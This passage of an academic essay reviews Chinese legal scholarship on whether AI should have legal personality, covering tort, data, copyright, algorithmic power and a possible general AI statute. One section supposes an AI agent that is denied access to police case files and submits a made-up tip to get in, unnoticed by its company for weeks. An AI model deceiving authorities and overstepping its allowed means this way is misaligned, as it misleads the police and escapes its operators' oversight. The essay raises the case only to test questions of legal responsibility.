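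Drawing on thinkers from Protagoras to Kant and Marx, they argue that a subject has self-awareness and sets its own ends, while generative AI carries out instructions. A person in Kant's sense is an end in itself and has dignity, so they consider a "limited" or "instrumental" personality a contradiction in terms. Their description of the technology is already dated, since AI agents now plan long tasks and revise their plans, but their argument does not really depend on it. They add that even a future AI with self-awareness would remain a tool, because humans made it to serve human beings. If so, self-awareness is not the deciding test, and they need a separate argument for why an entity's origin should fix its status permanently.

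Li and colleagues also fear that giving AI legal personality would let producers and users lawfully pass on the blame. They cite deaths involving the da Vinci surgical robot, where investigators found that surgeons' errors were the main cause. When many people contribute to a system, Li and colleagues would hold all of those people jointly or strictly liable. This argument holds without their philosophical claims, and Feng makes much the same point about pet owners.

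They accept that the law can create subjects that are not human beings, such as companies, provided that human beings remain present in them. They object to legal personality for an AI that operates wholly apart from people. The legal-fiction proposal, however, includes a human supervisor. Whether that would be enough human presence depends on how closely the supervisor must watch the system and how much he or she must pay when it causes harm.

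## Other starting points and the article's reception

Three scholars who published earlier in 2018 than Chen started from questions other than AI's legal status. Their work was not a reply to Chen, but it gives good reasons to think that status can wait or that another question matters more.

### One field of civil law at a time

Wang Liming (2018) wrote *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("AI's new challenges to civil-law scholarship") while China was drafting its Civil Code. The drafters needed to know which rules to add, so Wang looked for gaps in the law on personality rights, data, intellectual property and tort.

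Wang does begin with the legal status of robots, but deals with it quickly. Robots were created as objects, their algorithms determine what they do, and they cannot yet hold rights or bear duties independently. When a robot injures somebody, existing product quality and tort law determines who pays. Wang therefore treats robots as objects for now, but accepts that this may change.

A provisional answer is enough for most of what follows. When someone flies a drone to a neighbour's window, the victim struggles to prove who was flying it. In what the press reported as China's first case of stealing personal information with AI, the offenders used software that read website verification codes within milliseconds. A court can deal with both cases without asking whether the machine is a person.

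Data is a more awkward case for Chen, because the difficulty there is conceptual. Chinese property law divides things into movables and immovables, and data fits neither class. Scholars disagreed over whether rights in data resemble ownership or a claim against a particular person. A company that processes people's records also produces new data from them, and both the company and those people may have a claim to it. But the category that fails here is a category of object, so deciding whether a robot can be a subject would not settle who owns the records.

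The question of legal status comes up again in the last two fields, copyright and tort. Wang would give the copyright in a robot's poem to the robot's owner, because a tool cannot own anything. In tort, Wang thinks the program's inventor should often be liable for harm instead of the robot's manufacturer, but acknowledges that many people may have written the program. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the parties settled, so there was no ruling to follow. Wang would hold the driver liable if a driverless car had a mechanical fault, but thinks it unfair to make the driver pay for everything when the driving software fails. Compulsory insurance could cover such accidents.

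Chen could object that these answers treat the robot as an object. But Wang says openly that they do and gives reasons, and defending that choice more fully would probably not have changed the draft code.

The approach is weaker where Wang suggests that a future, more capable AI might become a legal subject only in the creative field. If a robot owned its poems but was itself someone's property, it would raise difficult questions about what its owner's creditors could claim. Chen's warning that answers given for one area of law can have general consequences applies here.

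### A transformation of the whole law

Ma thinks lawyers cannot deal with the changes separately, because the same three developments affect every field: people live online and offline at once, they share work with machines, and algorithms make more of the decisions. Ma considers it inevitable that robots will eventually become legal subjects, but treats this as one change among many.

The best evidence for this view concerns companies. Platforms such as Taobao write rules for their sellers, punish those who break them, and settle very large numbers of disputes. Ma compares these powers to those of a legislature, an executive and a court. Nobody doubts that a platform company is a legal subject, but lawyers still struggle to decide whether its control over its users is a private right or a kind of public power, and the law limits the two very differently. So a basic concept can become hard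 to apply even where everyone agrees about status.

Ma's other good example involves software that nobody would call intelligent. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers from private companies put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and thousands of people were treated unjustly. The programmers had in effect changed the law without authority. Ma wants regulators to examine code and algorithms directly, which they could do without a theory of the legal subject.

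The breadth of Ma's programme is also its weakness. Peer-to-peer lending, ticket-buying software and online defamation are problems of the internet generally, and many of them would exist without AI. Ma also calls for rethinking legal values, relations and acts together without specifying which scholars should work on first, whereas Chen at least offers an order.

### Whether law keeps its function

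Yu Chengfeng (2018), in *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"), is more pessimistic. Yu starts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that law's core function is to keep normative expectations stable. People revise an ordinary prediction when it turns out wrong, as when they expect sunshine and get rain, but they hold on to a normative expectation even when someone violates it. A pedestrian who narrowly escapes a driver running a red light still expects drivers to stop at red lights, and the law supports that expectation by punishing the driver.

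Yu calls this refusal to adjust "deep non-learning" (深度不学习), in contrast to AI's deep learning. The refusal saves a great deal of effort. A landowner, for example, does not have to negotiate with everyone else about who may use the land, because the law of ownership already settles the question.

Machine learning, by contrast, revises its outputs as new data arrives. Yu expects it to take over law's work as computing becomes cheaper, and describes the change through three kinds of control. Traditional law makes people afraid to break it. Car software can make speeding impossible by keeping the car within the limit. A smart contract, a program that carries out a deal automatically once its conditions are met, removes the need for a court to enforce the deal. In Yu's account, law would "die" once rules changed almost as soon as problems arose, because people can't form stable expectations around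 constantly changing rules.

Yu calls this loss of function the fundamental challenge, ahead of any rebuilding of the law of persons and things. The argument does not depend on AI being a legal subject. If a program recalculated the speed limit every few minutes, drivers would have the same trouble knowing the limit whether the law treated the program as a thing or a person. Legal personality would also be worth little in such a world, since it consists largely of rights and duties that others can rely on.

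Easier enforcement could also remove freedoms that no legislator has decided to abolish. Yu takes an example from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Copyright law permits some "fair use" of other people's work, partly because owners once had no practical way to measure and charge for every use. Software can now do both, so the exception could disappear in practice while remaining in the statute.

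Yu moves too quickly from the claim that software does some of law's work to the conclusion that law will die. Suppose a smart contract pays a swindler exactly as its code provides. The victim will say the payment should not have happened and will want it back, but the code cannot deal with that complaint. Yu recognises part of the difficulty, and asks whether programmers can turn moral and legal values into code at all. Legislation also lets modern law change in response to experience. Yu's own example is German "experimental law", which has an expiry date and a compulsory evaluation, and people can still rely on it until it expires.

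The worry is more convincing in a milder form, in which officials with good data might adjust rules so often that people could no longer plan around them. Scholars who began with AI's status could easily miss this problem, but those who began with legal concepts in general might notice it, because Yu ends by asking what would still count as law once code performed law's functions. The three rival starting points therefore weaken Chen's claim about status more than they weaken the claim that concepts deserve attention first.

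### What Liu takes from page 142

Liu cites Chen's article in an argument against proposals to punish AI. Some criminal lawyers had suggested deleting an offending system's data, rewriting its program or destroying it. Liu replies that repair shops routinely do all of this without anyone having to find the device guilty first. Liu adds that these measures would not work as punishment because a machine feels no pain, and ranks AI below an ant in this respect because an ant at least has a sense of touch.

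Liu then concludes that many of these problems are not a "challenge to law" at all, citing page 142 of Chen's article in a footnote to the quoted words. The rest of the sentence, which has no footnote, is Liu's own, stronger claim that AI has not challenged basic legal theory or doctrine and that the only difficulty is how to apply traditional knowledge in new settings.

The citation therefore supports only the conclusion that Chen's way of talking about challenges to law suited Liu's argument, not that Chen thought legal doctrine had survived intact. A scholar could apply the same strict standard and find that some AI systems challenge a legal concept. Liu also calls the endless discussion of AI's status a waste of academic resources, although Chen thinks scholars should begin with status.

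Liu's argument, which does not depend on Chen's support, presents defenders of AI personality with a dilemma. If they mean weak AI, existing human-centred law is adequate. If they mean strong AI, they are writing rules for a subject that does not exist. Liu remarks that even the ablest emperors of the Qin and Han dynasties would not have drafted a drunk-driving law. If machines with superior minds and wills of their own did arrive, they might have no reason to accept the rules that today's lawyers had drafted for them.

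The dilemma depends on how much the two kinds of AI differ. Liu distinguishes automation, in which a machine repeats a process, from autonomy, in which it makes its own choices. Drawing on the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, Liu lists five features of an intelligent entity: it communicates, knows itself, knows the outside world, makes plans to reach goals, and finds new approaches instead of repeating old ones. Cash machines and factory robots clearly fail this test.

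### A false tip to the police

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to classify. Suppose a company builds an agent and asks it to gather information on unsolved murders. A police website opens its case files only to people who have sent in a tip, so the agent submits a made-up one. No employee told it to, and none notices for weeks.

Such a case would weaken the first half of Liu's dilemma. A machine that looks for another route when its first one is blocked is doing more than repeating a process. It shows at least the fourth of Liu's five marks and probably some of the fifth. It need not know itself or have a will in any deeper sense, so it would not be strong AI as Liu understands the term, but it would still raise questions about autonomous action. Liu, who complains that much of the literature rests on imagined dangers, could fairly ask to see real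 cases first.

Liu's view of responsibility would be largely unaffected. The company built and ran the agent, and failing to notice the false tip for weeks was a failure of human supervision. Liu gave technology's effect on people's own duty of care as an example of the real difficulty, and how closely a company must watch an agent on the open internet is such a question. Deleting the agent would also not punish it.

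Criminal law might have more trouble. Suppose an offence of false reporting requires the sender to know the report is false. If no employee knew about the tip, no human committed the offence, and the law does not treat software as capable of committing one. Legislators could make it an offence to supervise an agent carelessly. If that seemed to describe the wrong adequately, the law would only have lacked a rule, but if it seemed to leave out the false report itself, the problem would lie in the concept of an act, as in the hardest version of the driverless-car accident.

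### Yang Jian's objection

In *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* ("Taking seriously the social structure of personal-information protection"), Yang Jian (2022) disputes Chen's approach. The first footnote cites Chen's article as an example of work that centres on the relation between human beings and intelligent systems. Yang Jian thinks this is the wrong relation to study, because AI is a means by which people deal with one another and the main problem is the power it gives some people over others.

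Yang Jian later explains how deep learning, using algorithms and large amounts of data, can give a machine something close to human powers of analysis and decision, and cites page 143 of Chen's article in a footnote. Yang accepts that this ability to learn makes AI unusual, but does not accept that lawyers should therefore focus on comparing it with humans.

Part of the objection is now outdated. Yang Jian argued that the comparison with human beings rested on forecasts, since strong AI was not realistic for at least fifty years. Yang added that existing systems could not form hypotheses, and cited a mathematician who had put their intelligence at about the level of gut bacteria. Four years later, AI systems form hypotheses and carry out long chains of reasoning. Whether they are self-aware is a separate question, but the comparison no longer rests on forecasts alone.

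The rest of the objection does not depend on how intelligent the machines are. Yang Jian separates conceptual challenges, where something new does not fit an existing concept, from practical ones, where people face a moral problem and do not know how to respond. Both can involve dignity. For example, a society that connects dignity with rank and courage may accept a duel between two suitors, but will reject it once its idea of dignity changes. But legislators need more than a better idea of dignity to know how to protect it.

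Yang Jian's examples show how serious a practical challenge can be. In Broward County, Florida, courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would offend again. Among those who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. In December 2020, an algorithm at Stanford's medical centre assigned only seven of the first 5,000 Covid vaccine doses to resident doctors. Making either program a legal person would not have helped. A wronged defendant could have sued the software, but it had no assets to pay damages with, and the people who chose to use it could have blamed it for the harm.

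Yang Jian disagrees with Chen less than the first footnote suggests. Both agree that conceptual analysis comes first in understanding and is the primary work of legal philosophy, and Yang Jian denies only that it can replace practical analysis. When an ordinary tool causes harm, its user is responsible and nobody thinks of blaming the tool. Yang Jian admits that AI has made both points less clear, which brings Yang Jian close to the question of AI's status after all.

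Huang Weiwen (2025), *算法信任的法律性质* ("The legal nature of algorithmic trust"), also cites Chen, but for the 2020 article on the legal nature of algorithms. Huang's work is still a useful comparison because it starts with a concept without making everything depend on legal status. Huang asks what trust in an algorithm is before asking how the law should protect it, and separates what trust consists of from what it merely needs, much as living things need sunlight but consist partly of proteins. Huang concludes that the trust that matters to the law is a relation between an algorithm's provider and its user. People may speak of trusting the algorithm itself, but Huang denies that this makes the algorithm a legal subject.

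### Whether China should have a general AI law

Where to begin is now also a practical question, because China may write a general AI statute. The June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century* reported that China had stepped up its research on AI legislation and would move on to drafting it.

Mei had argued in November 2025 that the conditions for a unified AI statute were not fully in place, because lawmakers had not finished changing their basic approach and law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent. Mei also argued that a unified statute for a new technology has to be both new and systematic, with its own objects and methods of regulation.

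Mei proposes two foundations, neither of which is ready. The first is the regulation of deep-learning algorithms. Mei thinks that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability do not yet form a coherent theory, and that progress depends on opening the algorithmic "black box". The second is the relation between humans and machines, on which the law cannot reach a complete judgement while the technology is still changing. Mei still proposes some principles for it. Once people give up the illusion that AI is self-aware, humans should direct the relationship, and the law should not treat machines as human. Humans should have priority, and systems should be safe.

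Mei and Chen both want a reason for new legal categories before anyone writes new rules, although this similarity is not evidence that one influenced the other. For Chen, the first question is what AI is in law. But Mei largely answers that question with a principle against treating machines as human, and spends more effort on what an AI statute would regulate that existing statutes do not. Mei puts the human–machine relation at the centre, whereas Yang Jian wanted lawyers to stop concentrating on it.

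The June 2026 essay gives a different reason for caution. It argues that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation tend to treat AI as one kind of thing whose risks all arrive together, and overlook differences in capability, use and stage of development. These differences are also a problem for Chen, because if "AI" covers both a spam filter and an agent that sends tips to the police, the question of AI's legal status may have no single answer. Liu had already asked how anyone would decide which of the countless kinds of robot could hold rights. Chen could restrict the question to systems that act without close supervision, but someone would first have to study the different systems and their uses.

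Drafters also have to say who owes each duty in the statute. If they name only developers, providers and users, they treat AI as an object, as Wang Liming did in 2018, even if they don't discuss its status. Briefly explaining why would make that choice easier to revisit if AI agents become more independent.
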